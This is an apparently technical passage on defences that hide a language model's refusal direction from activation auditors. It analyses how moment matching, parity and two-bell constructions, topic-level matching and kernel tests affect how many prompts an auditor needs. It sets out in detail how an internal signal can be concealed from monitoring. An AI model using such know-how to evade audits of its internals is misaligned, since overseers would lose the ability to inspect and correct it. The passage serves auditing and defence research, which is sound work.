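$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\left(\|w_i\|^2 - d\right)w_iw_i^{\top}$$

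3. Take the eigenvector of $S$ with the smallest eigenvalue.

With unlimited data, $S$ in this example is 2 along every direction perpendicular to $v$ and 0.69 along $v$. These values are the fourth moments, 3 and 1.69, minus 1. All other directions have values in between, so $v$ is exactly the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. With $n$ prompts, the sampling error in $S$ is roughly proportional to $d/\sqrt n$, so the gap of 1.31 stands out only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, or about 4.2 million at 2,048 dimensions. The exponent agrees with the generative leap theorem, which gives $d^{k^*/2}$ for a leap of order $k^* = 4$.

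| Task | Harmful prompts | Computation |
|---|---|---|
| Test a known direction | about 100 | negligible |
| Exhaustive search | a few thousand | exponential in the number of prompts |
| Length-weighted covariance | about 4.2 million | about $2\times10^{13}$ multiplications |

The last two rows leave out constant and logarithmic factors. In simulations with up to 115 dimensions, Davis and colleagues found that the fast method began to succeed at about $d^2/2$ samples. Exhaustive search, which they could run only up to 29 dimensions, began to succeed at about $2.8d$. Extrapolating to 2,048 dimensions gives 2.1 million samples for the fast method and 5,800 for exhaustive search. The simulated problem was easier, though, because its bells were narrower than the ones here.

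As in the parity case, collecting the prompts would be much harder than doing the calculation. By the same rule, the 864 prompts per group in INSEP's evaluation would be enough for a space of about 29 dimensions.

Rescaling activations to equal length is a sensible way to limit the effect of extreme values when computing third moments. But doing it after whitening would make every weight $\|w_i\|^2 - d$ zero, so the method would return nothing.

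### Why a partly correct guess gives so little away

An auditor might hope to start from a random direction and improve it step by step. Let $c$ be the cosine between the guess and $v$. Along the guessed direction, the harmful group's fourth moment is

$$3 - 1.31\,c^4$$

A random direction in 2,048 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.02 with $v$, so the fourth moment along it is about 2.9999997. Even at a cosine of 0.5, the gap is only a sixteenth of its full size. A difference in means is much easier to follow, because the gap along a guessed direction is proportional to the cosine $c$.

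Davis and colleagues proved a related result for methods that search for the direction along which the projected data look most like two clusters. For a wide range of scoring functions, every direction at right angles to $v$ contains a point where the slope is zero and the function doesn't curve downwards. Gradient descent can stall at these points, even with unlimited data.

Matching more moments further increases the number of samples needed. A mixture of three Gaussians with centres at 0 and ±1.56, weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6, and a variance of 0.19 each matches the first five moments of a single Gaussian. The standard spectral methods need on the order of $d^{k/2}$ samples when the $k$-th moment is the first to differ.

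| Bells | Moments matched | First to differ | Order of samples at $d = 2{,}048$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4th | 4.2 million |
| 3 | 5 | 6th | 8.6 billion |
| 4 | 7 | 8th | 18 trillion |

In each row, the number of samples that an exhaustive search needs still grows only in proportion to $d$.

### What the lower bounds rule out

The evidence that fast algorithms need $d^2$ samples to find the two-bell direction consists of proofs that particular families of algorithms fail with fewer. Nobody has proved it for every fast algorithm.

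One family is statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual activations. Such an algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, to within a tolerance $\tau$. Averaging about $1/\tau^2$ samples gives an answer this accurate, as *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) explains. The family includes spectral methods, moment and tensor methods, and many forms of local search.

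The proof uses the same fact as the fourth-moment formula above. For any single query, nearly every possible $v$ gives almost the same average as purely Gaussian data. The Gaussian average is therefore a valid answer to every query, and each answer eliminates only a tiny share of the possible directions.

*PTF Testing Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2025) restates the version of this result that is relevant to the two bells. This version requires a finite chi-squared distance. With three matched moments, a statistical-query algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or at least one with a tolerance of about $1/d$, up to an arbitrarily small power of $d$. A tolerance of 1/2,048 corresponds to about 4.2 million samples.

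*SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2024) later removed the chi-squared condition, leaving only the matched moments as a requirement, but with a weaker exponent. If an even number $m$ of moments match, the required tolerance is about $d^{-m/4}$, which corresponds to about $d^{m/2}$ samples. The two bells match three moments, but the theorem can use only two of them because $m$ must be even, so it gives a bound of order $d$, which is no more than the information limit. The theorem is useful for distributions concentrated on a few exact values, where the chi-squared distance is infinite and the older bound does not apply.

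The second family is the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a sequence of increasingly powerful convex optimization problems. The unknowns stand for products of the coordinates of $v$, and the constraints require the data's projections onto $v$ to have roughly the averages that $A$ predicts. Diakonikolas, Karmalkar and colleagues (2024), in *Sum-of-Squares Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis*, considered distributions whose first $k-1$ moments match a Gaussian's. In their notation, $n$ is the number of dimensions. They proved that with fewer than

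$$n^{(1-\varepsilon)k/2}$$

samples, where $\varepsilon$ can be any small positive number, these programs cannot certify that purely Gaussian data lack a hidden direction. For the two bells $k = 4$, so the threshold is just below $n^2$. The proof adds mild conditions on the higher moments, which a smooth mixture like this one should meet.

This bound applies as the dimension grows, and it covers programs whose degree, a measure of their size and power, is small compared with $\sqrt{\log n/\log\log n}$. At 2,048 dimensions that quantity is about 1.9, while the simplest program in the hierarchy has degree 2. The theorem therefore supports the $d^2$ growth rate but doesn't rule out any specific program at the width of a real model.

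Low-degree polynomials, the family behind the previous section's lower bound, also fail below about $d^2$. Such a failure does not imply that every fast algorithm fails, even when the problem is symmetric and contains some random noise. Researchers long treated it as a sign that they all would, but *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) disproved one version of this principle, and *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) disproved the standard one. Mao constructed random networks in which every small set of links looks exactly like coin flips. A fast calculation of a matrix's rank still distinguishes them from truly random networks, even after a small fixed fraction of the links has changed at random. *Expanders Meet Reed-Muller* (2026) gives another noisy problem that a fast algorithm can solve despite low-degree lower bounds, though this problem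 lacks the symmetry.

These counterexamples depend on planted algebraic structure, and two overlapping bell curves have no obvious structure like this. It is still reasonable to expect that finding the bell curves takes about $d^2$ samples, but a defender should treat this as a conjecture that a new algorithm could disprove.

How a defender matches the moments also matters, because relying on a few extreme activations makes the group easier to detect. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues constructed a distribution that matches $m$ moments by including rare values slightly larger than $d^{1/4}$ along the hidden direction. An auditor can detect the group by looking for unusually long activations, using roughly $d^{m/4}$ samples, about the square root of the number suggested by the other bounds.

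### When lattice methods avoid the bounds

If the two bell curves have zero width, every harmful activation has a value of exactly −1 or 1 along $v$. The first three moments still match, and the low-degree bound is still about $d^2$. But Zadik, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, proved that a fast algorithm can find $v$, up to its sign, from $d+1$ samples, which is 2,049 harmful prompts at 2,048 dimensions.

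The idea is easiest to follow with two dimensions and three activations. Three vectors in a plane always satisfy a linear relation, and anyone can calculate its coefficients. Suppose it is

$$1.37\,x_1 + 2.91\,x_2 - 1.54\,x_3 = 0$$

Projecting onto $v$ turns each vector into −1 or 1, and the relation still holds. The only signs that satisfy it are $1, -1, -1$ and their opposites, since $1.37 - 2.91 + 1.54 = 0$. The first activation is therefore on one side and the other two are on the opposite side. Solving the linear equations $v\cdot x_1 = 1$ and $v\cdot x_2 = -1$ then gives $v$.

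With 2,049 activations, there are too many combinations of signs to try them all. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm instead searches for an unusually short vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points). The correct signs correspond to such a vector, and LLL finds it in polynomial time. LLL uses the exact values of individual activations, which statistical queries don't provide, so the result doesn't contradict the lower bounds.

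The method fails when there is noise. If the bells again have variance 0.19 and the coefficients are scaled so that their squares add up to 1, the sum typically misses zero by about 0.5 with the correct signs and by about 1 with random signs. Roughly a third of all $2^{2{,}049}$ sign patterns come as close to zero as the correct one, so closeness to zero doesn't identify it.

Much smaller errors also make the method fail. *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2021) extended it to values that are only nearly exact, using $2d$ samples. The errors still have to be exponentially small in $d$, because LLL guarantees only a vector within an exponential factor of the shortest one. The proof doesn't specify the constant in the exponent, but even a limit as loose as $2^{-d/10}$ would be about $10^{-62}$ at 2,048 dimensions. Chat models usually run in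 16-bit formats, which keep two or three significant digits, so rounding alone would make the errors in real activations far too large for the method to work.

There is also stronger evidence of hardness for some noisy distributions. Zadik and colleagues note that a related problem, with many evenly spaced layers instead of two bells, is provably hard if certain lattice problems are hard for quantum computers, an assumption cryptographers already rely on. This hardness result cannot apply in the same way to the two-bell case, because a fast algorithm exists for that case once $d^2$ samples are available.

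### What the hardness is worth to a defender

The lower bounds assume that $v$ is random and that the two groups are identical and exactly Gaussian in the other 2,047 directions. Real harmful and harmless prompts also differ in subject and wording. Any such difference that remains after matching would let an auditor tell the groups apart without finding $v$.

Partial knowledge of $v$ also sharply reduces the number of prompts an auditor needs. Davis and colleagues show that if the auditor can assign most harmful prompts to the correct bell, repeatedly fitting a linear function to the current assignments and reassigning each prompt by the sign of the fit corrects the rest. For 100,000 prompts this takes 72 rounds, and the number of prompts has to exceed $d\log n$ rather than $d^2$. The auditor might get the initial assignments from an undefended copy of the model, if the defence has moved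 the old refusal direction only slightly.

The most important assumption is that the auditor sees only samples. Suppose a model's tendency to refuse depended on the activation only through its position along $v$, as $f(v\cdot x)$. Its gradient with respect to the activation would be

$$\nabla_x f(v\cdot x) = f'(v\cdot x)\,v$$

Wherever this gradient is nonzero, it points exactly along $v$. In this idealized case, a single nonzero gradient from one prompt would reveal $v$, while estimating $v$ from recorded activations takes 4.2 million of them. Real refusals depend on many features, so a real gradient would mix $v$ with other directions. Still, the lower bounds concern only what an algorithm can learn from recorded activations, so they do not apply to gradients.

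The weights also supply candidate directions, because some later part of the model has to read the information along $v$ to use it. Llama-3.2-1B, whose activations have 2,048 coordinates, has 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward layer, and each neuron's input weights define a few directions to test. If one of these directions lay along $v$, a few hundred prompts per group would be enough to pick it out, even after allowing for thousands of tests. This check could miss $v$ if the model read it through many neurons, each only weakly aligned with it.

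This kind of hardness could therefore protect against an observer who has only logs of a model's activations. But INSEP and similar defences are meant for models that anyone can download, so attackers also have the weights.

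## Moments that match overall but not within topics

The lower bounds for parities and two-bell mixtures assume that an auditor has only each prompt's activation and its label, harmful or harmless. An auditor normally also has the prompts and can sort them by subject, language or format. A defence can make the moments of harmful and harmless activations match over all the prompts together and still leave a difference in means within every subject, language or format.

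### Two topics with opposite signs

Suppose half the prompts in each group are about hacking and half are about chemistry. Along a direction $v$, the activations for each combination of topic and group follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.6 and these averages:

| Topic | Harmful average | Harmless average |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Chemistry | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both topics pooled | 0 | 0 |

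The pooled variance is $0.8^2 + 0.6^2 = 1$ in both groups. The two pooled groups have exactly the same distribution along $v$, so all their moments along $v$ match. But among hacking prompts the group averages are 2.7 standard deviations apart, so the projection onto $v$ separates the groups with an AUC of 0.97. With its sign reversed, the same projection works equally well for chemistry prompts.

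An auditor without topic labels can still find the difference if the activation encodes the topic. Let a coordinate $t$ be 1 for hacking and −1 for chemistry, and let $x$ be the position along $v$. Both have mean 0 and variance 1 in each group, but their covariance is 0.8 among harmful prompts and −0.8 among harmless ones. In the plane of $t$ and $v$, SAVE therefore works with

$$I - V_{\text{harmful}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

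and the same matrix with positive signs for the harmless group. The square of each is 0.64 times the identity, so SAVE gives every direction in the plane the value 0.64 and every direction outside it zero.

With topic labels, the auditor needs fewer prompts. Under the earlier threshold for a group's covariance, the plane can be distinguished from noise in 2,048 dimensions only with more than 3,200 harmful prompts. If the auditor instead swaps the "harmful" and "harmless" labels on the chemistry prompts, the averages along $v$ become 0.8 and −0.8, and the difference in means points towards $v$. If all the other coordinates are noise with variance 1, then 864 prompts per group, the number in INSEP's evaluation, would give a cosine of about 0.59 with $v$ and an AUC of about 0.78 on new prompts.

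With dozens of topics, the auditor won't know in advance which labels to swap, but can compute SIR's matrix separately within each topic and average the results. Each matrix contains the mean difference multiplied by itself, so differences with opposite signs don't cancel in the average. As a precedent, Chiaromonte and coauthors extended SIR to categorical covariates in 2002, according to Ghojogh and colleagues.

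A defender who equalizes the pooled covariances as well as the means also makes the within-topic means agree, because the averages of $t$, $x$ and $tx$ then match between the groups, and together these fix the average of $x$ within each topic. This argument fails for subsets that depend on two attributes at once. Suppose $x$ averages 0.8 over harmful prompts about hacking in English and chemistry in French, and −0.8 over the other two combinations, with the signs reversed for harmless prompts. The groups then match within each topic and within each language, and differ only within the four combinations of topic and language. This is the three-way parity again, with topic and language as two of its coordinates.

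### Sign reversals in real models

Language models produce reversals like this even without a defence. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear classifiers to separate true from false statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", then tested them on negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the AUC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning the classifiers almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In an even mix of negated and non-negated statements, the difference between the true and false averages would largely cancel along the classifier's direction.

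*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) estimates one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones. Their sum is a general truth direction, and their difference is a polarity direction, along which the sign of truth flips between affirmative and negated statements. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 the polarity direction explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction about 10%. By the middle layers the general direction dominated, and classifiers trained on affirmative statements also worked on negated ones. The model had converted a sign that depended on context into one that didn't. A model that encoded refusal as a parity would have to make the same conversion before its output.

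Evidence on harmful prompts shows differences between topics but no reversals. *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety* (2026) isolates the part of each harm category's signal that the general harm direction doesn't capture, and adds it to the activations of harmless prompts. For some of the 11 categories, this made harmless instructions appear harmful to the model, while for others it conveyed only the subject. The categories ranked in nearly the same order in a Gemma, a Llama and a Qwen model (rank correlations of 0.89 to 0.97). So a defence that matches only the general harm direction could leave category-specific signals in place.

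### What one known coordinate is worth

The two-topic example is a two-way parity, and knowing the topic turns it into a difference in means. The same step works for any parity. Write the label as $y = s_1s_2\cdots s_r$, where every factor is −1 or 1. If the auditor knows $s_1$ for each prompt, then

$$y\,s_1 = s_2 s_3 \cdots s_r$$

because $s_1^2 = 1$. The new label is a parity of $r-1$ coordinates, and the auditor can use every prompt without splitting the data. For a four-way parity in 2,048 dimensions, the growth rate $d^{k^*/2}$ gives about 4.2 million prompts, ignoring constants. One known coordinate reduces this to 93,000, and two reduce it to about 2,000. Attributes that anyone can read off the prompt, such as its language, cost the auditor almost nothing.

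Damian and colleagues use the same idea when no attribute is known beforehand. Their full algorithm works in rounds, one for each leap. From the second round on, it weights each pair of prompts in the matrix $U_n$, used earlier for the three-way parity, by a kernel that is near 1 when both prompts have similar labels and similar positions along the directions already found, and near 0 otherwise. The algorithm therefore compares prompts within a narrow band of the known directions, as an auditor compares prompts within a topic. Errors in the first directions don't ruin later rounds, because they change the next round's expected matrix by at most a constant multiple of their size.

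The constant can be very large, though. Damian and colleagues give an example in which the label is $z_1^2 + \dots + z_{r-1}^2$ plus the sign of $z_1z_2\cdots z_r$. The first round finds the space that $z_1$ to $z_{r-1}$ span, but rotating the axes within that space doesn't change the sum of squares, so it can't identify the individual axes. The second round depends on those axes, and they conjecture that the total number of samples grows at least as fast as $d\,e^r$. The factor $e^r$ is only about 20 with three hidden directions, but about 485 million with 20.

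### Why exact matching is fragile

A parity has a high exponent only when its coordinates are perfectly balanced. Damian and colleagues prove that if the hidden coordinates $z$ pass through a matrix $\Theta$ before they determine the label, so that $y = \sigma(\Theta^{\top}z)$, the generative leap exponent is at most 2 for almost every $\Theta$. A matrix drawn at random from any continuous distribution therefore satisfies this bound with probability 1. To prove this, they write the second-order signal as a determinant that is an analytic function of $\Theta$. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, and they rule out the first case.

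The result assumes Gaussian activations, a fixed number of hidden directions and a label that is an exact, non-constant function of them. It also gives no minimum size for the new signal, which matters a lot in practice.

Take the Gaussian three-way parity, and let two of the three coordinates have a small correlation $\rho$ instead of none. Their signs then agree slightly more often than they disagree, so the label tends to follow the sign of the third coordinate. The average of that coordinate now differs between harmful and harmless prompts by

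$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\cdot\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\rho$$

Once the auditor has found this direction, the other two form a two-way parity, which SAVE can detect within bands of the first. The next table gives the total number of prompts needed for the difference in means to have a cosine of 0.7 with the third direction, in 2,048 dimensions, each with variance 1.

| Correlation $\rho$ | Gap between averages | Prompts needed |
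|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 790,000 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 86,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 29,000 |

The third-moment method needs on the order of 93,000 prompts, so a correlation of 0.1 lowers the exponent without making the direction easier to find. The correlation does make the difference easier to detect, since a test of whether the averages differ in any direction would need about a tenth as many prompts as the last column lists.

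A defender's distortion also isn't random, because training that penalizes differences in means and covariances pushes the model towards the exceptional set. The model won't reach the set exactly, but it only has to get close enough that the remaining difference is too small to find with the available prompts. The theorem is a reason to distrust a claim of exact matching, but it doesn't show that approximate matching is useless.

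The choice of prompts is a more practical source of fragility because the auditor controls it. In the two-topic example, suppose the auditor's prompts are 75% hacking and 25% chemistry in both groups. The harmful average along $v$ becomes $0.75 \times 0.8 - 0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ and the harmless average becomes −0.4. The difference in means works again because the defender matched the groups for only one particular mix of topics.

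Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) prove a general version in *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*. They consider functions of $k$ coordinates, each −1 or 1, and shift each coordinate's average by a random amount between $-\eta$ and $\eta$. With high probability, every relevant coordinate then has a first-order signal, typically of size $\eta^{k-1}$ or more. The signal shrinks quickly as $k$ grows, and the number of samples their method needs grows as a power of $1/\eta$. For a three-way parity whose coordinates all average 0.2 instead of 0, the groups' averages differ by about 0.08 on each coordinate.

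Cornacchia and colleagues add that for any fixed set of shifts, some function remains hard to learn. A defender who knew the auditor's mix of prompts could match the moments for that mix, but the auditor chooses the mix after the model is released. INSEP's results are consistent with this because the difference in means separated the groups better when it was computed from harmful questions outside the training collections.

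### Chest tubes and faces: what remains within groups

The most direct test of pooled matching comes from image embeddings, the vectors that a vision model computes for pictures. In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) studied hospitals that share embeddings of chest X-rays so that others can detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). The embeddings also show whether the patient has a chest tube, a sign of past treatment. The researchers applied LEACE, which equalizes the mean embeddings of images with and without a tube, and then measured how well an attacker could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis. The diagnosis corresponds to the topic and the tube to harmfulness.

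The X-rays are the 19,237 images in the CANDID-PTX dataset, from a hospital in New Zealand. Of these, 3,196 show a pneumothorax, 1,423 show a chest tube and 1,253 show both. Three vision models each produced 768-dimensional embeddings. The researchers fitted LEACE on one set of patients, trained the attackers on a second and tested them on a third. The attackers were a logistic regression and a small neural network. Attackers working within a diagnosis also received that diagnosis as an input. The results below are for RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest X-rays. TC-LEACE is a variant of LEACE that He and colleagues designed to equalize the means within each diagnosis instead of overall.

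| AUC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients, diagnosis not given | .934 | .804 | .857 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, main attack | .870 | .771 | .767 |
| Tube, within diagnosis, linear attacker | .822 | .606 | .624 |
| Pneumothorax, linear classifier | .907 | .731 | .865 |

The LEACE embeddings would have passed two common audits. A linear classifier for tubes scored exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit LEACE, as the method guarantees. The attack on all patients scored 0.804, below the 0.886 achievable from the diagnosis alone. But within a diagnosis, the AUC was still 0.771.

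Only a small part of that .771 comes from matching the wrong averages. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they released, which removes the sampling error, the linear attacker scored .564 among patients without pneumothorax and .530 among those with it. TC-LEACE lowered these to .502 and .483. Most of the remaining leakage was nonlinear, which neither method is designed to remove.

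The second dataset, CelebA, has 202,599 photographs of faces labelled with 40 attributes. The researchers tested 85 pairs of attributes with four vision models, erasing one attribute and using the other to divide the images into groups. After LEACE, the AUC within groups was .860 to .900. But a neural network that wasn't given the second attribute did about as well, at .863 to .903, so this result too mainly shows linear erasure failing against nonlinear attackers.

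The theorem of He et al. applies more directly to refusal. It shows that when the two labels are associated, no embedding can have equal means both overall and within groups, unless the group averages are equal. Suppose 80% of harmful prompts and 20% of harmless ones are about hacking, and that hacking prompts lie 1 unit above the others along some axis. Topic alone then puts the harmful average 0.6 above the harmless one. A defence that equalizes the pooled averages but leaves the topics 1 unit apart has to push harmful prompts below harmless ones within topics, for instance by 0.6 in each. An auditor who compares prompts within topics would then find a difference that the pooled matching created.

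An embedding can be completely independent of a concept and still reveal it once another variable is known. In an example from He and colleagues, an embedding records only whether two fair coin flips differ. The embedding alone reveals nothing about either coin, but anyone who learns one coin's result can work out the other. A chat model could split a refusal signal in this way between two token positions, with the topic at one and the direction $v$ at the other. Activations at the second position would have the same distribution for harmful and harmless prompts overall, but an auditor who sorted them by topic would see the difference.

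### Matching within many subsets

A defender can respond by matching the groups within every topic. If harmful and harmless prompts have equal means in each topic, any remaining difference between their pooled means comes from the mix of topics and disappears when the auditor balances the topics. Matching within topics can also keep the embeddings more useful for their intended task. For example, TC-LEACE cut the loss in linear pneumothorax detection from .176 to .042.

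The main cost is data. Equal averages in a sample don't guarantee equal averages in new data. He and colleagues estimate the leftover gap after an erasure, measured in standard deviations, and with $m$ harmful and $m$ harmless prompts in a topic their formula becomes

$$\text{gap}^2 \approx \frac{2(d-1)}{m}$$

In 2,048 dimensions, this gives:

| Prompts per group in each topic | Leftover gap | AUC if the auditor knew its direction |
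|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.0 | .92 |
| 10,000 | 0.64 | .67 |
| 100,000 | 0.20 | .56 |

An auditor would have to estimate the leftover direction and so would score lower, but the defender's requirement applies to each topic separately. INSEP's extended harmful collection has 5,056 prompts, including paraphrases and translations, which would be about 500 per topic if they were spread evenly over ten topics. A small subset weakened erasure on the X-rays, where TC-LEACE had only about 100 examples of a tube without pneumothorax to learn from. Among patients without pneumothorax, the linear attacker did better after TC-LEACE (.651) than after LEACE (.608).

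The number of subsets also grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten yes-or-no attributes define 1,024 combinations, so matching moments within each one using 10,000 harmful prompts would take about 10 million prompts in total. A linear method like TC-LEACE may have to delete one direction per subset, which could remove half the dimensions of a 2,048-dimensional space. Retraining the model avoids these deletions but still requires data for each subset.

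Matching the content of harmful and harmless prompts takes less work, but is only a partial step. Brugere and colleagues tried harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, including "twins" matched in content to each harmful prompt, but general instructions on distant subjects did better in their comparison of training collections. Few topics in such a collection contain both kinds of prompt, so training only weakly penalizes differences within a topic.

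A defender can search for the worst subset at each training step instead of listing subsets in advance. INSEP does a version of this by picking the most separable half of each batch, but it selects by position along one axis. In the two-topic example, if the activation doesn't encode the topic, $v$ looks like any other axis and nothing would lead the search to choose it. If the activation does encode the topic, harmful prompts have a variance of 1.8 along the diagonal between $t$ and $v$. However, with 128 prompts per group in 2,048 dimensions, sampling noise would hide it.

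Selection also exaggerates the separation between groups. Suppose two groups have the same standard Gaussian distribution, and we keep the upper half of one and the lower half of the other. The means of the two halves are 1.6 apart, each half has a variance of 0.36, and INSEP's separability ratio is about 3.5. A defender who tried to push the ratio for selected prompts to zero would be trying to remove the separation created by selection as well as any real difference.

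### Real differences and chance separation

An auditor who searches subsets has the same problem. Dividing the data into topics also makes perfect separation by chance more likely, because a topic can have fewer prompts than the activation has coordinates, even when the full dataset has more prompts than coordinates.

The usual checks of testing on new prompts and shuffling the labels still work if both are done within a topic. Shuffling labels across topics would also break the link between topic and harm, so a difference in subject could pass for a difference in harmfulness. He and colleagues shuffled labels within diagnoses and retrained their attackers. The 97.5th percentile of the resulting AUCs was .578 for the X-rays and .523 for the faces. An AUC of .57 within a diagnosis would therefore have been weak evidence, while .771 is far above the range expected by chance.

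A real difference also reappears in separate samples. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) repeatedly drew 32 harmful prompts that a model refused and 32 harmless ones that it answered, and estimated a direction from each draw. Directions from the same category typically had cosines of at least 0.95 with one another, higher than those between categories. Directions that only fitted noise would have cosines near zero. Some prompts may have appeared in several draws, since all the draws came from the same pools, but overlap alone is unlikely to explain such close agreement.

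That stability applies to models whose means had not been matched. After matching, the differences within topics would be smaller, and 32 prompts would not be enough. An auditor who tests 100 topics at the 5% level should expect about five apparent differences even if none is real, so each one needs to be confirmed on prompts that were not used in the search.

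## Kernel tests and nonlinear classifiers in thousands of dimensions

The methods so far require an auditor to decide in advance whether to compare averages, covariances, higher moments, or averages within a topic. A defender who guesses the choice can match those statistics. Kernel tests compare whole distributions, and with unlimited data they can detect differences that remain after a defender matches any finite number of moments. They lose most of that advantage with a realistic number of prompts in 2,048 dimensions.

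### One number that responds to every moment

A kernel $k(x,y)$ measures how similar two activations are. The most common is the Gaussian kernel, also called the RBF kernel:

$$k(x,y) = \exp\left(-\|x-y\|^2/\gamma\right)$$

It equals 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how quickly it falls. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the average similarity within the groups to the average similarity between them. If $h$ and $h'$ are two independent harmful activations and $b$ and $b'$ two independent harmless ones, then

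$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = E[k(h,h')] + E[k(b,b')] - 2E[k(h,b)]$$

If the groups have the same distribution, the MMD is zero. A kernel is characteristic if the reverse also holds, so that the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are equal. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) lists the Gaussian, Matérn and inverse multiquadric kernels as characteristic. With the linear kernel $x \cdot y$, the formula reduces to the squared distance between the group means, so a defender can make it zero by matching the means. With the kernel $(1 + x\cdot y)^2$, the MMD depends only on the means and covariances.

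The three-way parity shows the difference. Take only the three hidden coordinates, each −1 or 1. Two harmful corners differ in zero or two coordinates, while a harmful and a harmless corner differ in one or three. Each differing coordinate adds 4 to the squared distance and so multiplies the Gaussian kernel by $q = e^{-4/\gamma}$. Averaging over the corners gives

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = 2\left(\frac{1+3q^2}{4} - \frac{3q+q^3}{4}\right) = \frac{(1-q)^3}{2}$$

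This is positive for every bandwidth, even though the two groups have the same means and covariances. With $\gamma = 6$, the average squared distance between two corners, it is about 0.058. With roughly 40 prompts per group, the estimate would be three standard deviations above its chance level. An auditor can find the chance level by shuffling the labels.

### Why the same test weakens in high dimension

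Adding the other 2,045 coordinates changes the result. In whitened Gaussian data with $p = 2{,}048$ dimensions, the squared distance between two random activations averages 4,096 with a standard deviation of only 128, so almost all pairs are about equally far apart. The usual rule sets the bandwidth to the median squared distance, which is also about 4,096. Squared distances vary so little relative to this bandwidth that the kernel is close to a linear function of them, as any smooth function is over a narrow range.

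Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, turn this observation into limits on what a test can detect. Write the kernel as a function $f$ of $s = \|x-y\|^2/p$, and expand it around the average value $\tau$:

$$f(s) = f(\tau) + f'(\tau)(s-\tau) + \tfrac12 f''(\tau)(s-\tau)^2 + \dots$$

The constant term depends on the average distance, which depends only on the means and the total variance (the sum of the variances over all coordinates). The linear term adds more information about the means. The covariances enter through the squared term, and third moments only through the cubic term. The difference $s - \tau$ is typically about 0.06, so each power is much smaller than the one before.

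These contributions must exceed the sampling noise, which comes mainly from random differences between the two sample means and is of order $1/(N\sqrt p)$ for $N$ prompts in total. Under Yan and Zhang's assumptions, a difference in covariances with equal total variance contributes at most about $1/p$, and third and fourth moments contribute at most about $1/p^2$. Setting each contribution equal to the noise gives the boundaries in this table.

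| Total prompts | At 2,048 dimensions | What the test can register |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than $\sqrt p$ | Up to 45 | Means and total variance |
| $\sqrt p$ to $p^{3/2}$ | 45 to 93,000 | Means and covariances |
| $p^{3/2}$ to $p^{7/2}$ | 93,000 to 390 billion | First four moments |

A test on 1,728 prompts, the number in INSEP's evaluation, falls in the middle row. If the means and covariances matched, the test would reject about as often as it does when the groups are identical.

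Yan and Zhang checked the theory on two 50-dimensional distributions, one with Gaussian coordinates and the other with Poisson coordinates. All coordinates had mean 1 and variance 1, but the Poisson ones were skewed. When the sample size was small compared with $p^{3/2}$, about 350 here, the test rejected at close to its false-alarm rate. *MATES* (2024) similarly tried 12 two-sample tests on distributions with equal means and covariances but different tails, and most had power close to the significance level.

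*Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs* (2015) points out that the MMD test loses power as the dimension grows, even though MMD's estimation error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$ in any dimension, which is a common argument for using it. In the parity example, the true value of $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ drops from 0.058 in three dimensions to about $1.7\times10^{-10}$ in 2,048, so even a small estimation error makes it undetectable.

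### What the boundaries leave out

The boundaries omit constants and describe differences spread over many coordinates. A difference in one direction is much harder to detect. The next table applies the MMD formula to the constructed examples in 2,048 whitened dimensions. It gives the approximate number of prompts needed per group for the estimate to be three standard deviations above chance, at the usual bandwidth and at a much smaller one.

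| Difference between the groups | $\gamma = 4{,}096$ | $\gamma = 100$ |
|---|---|---|
| Means 1 apart | 380 | 720 |
| Variances 1.75 and 0.25 along one direction | 470,000 | 22,000 |
| Third moments 1 apart in every coordinate | 1.9 million | 2,300 |
| Three-way parity | 400 million | 430,000 |
| Two bells along one direction | 10 trillion | 320 million |

With the usual bandwidth and 864 prompts per group, MMD would detect only the difference in means. The boundaries allow it to detect second-moment differences such as the unequal variances, but here the variances differ in only one of 2,048 directions. Comparing the two covariance matrices directly finds that direction with about 2,230 prompts per group. This comparison looks for one unusually large eigenvalue, while MMD adds up differences and noise from every direction.

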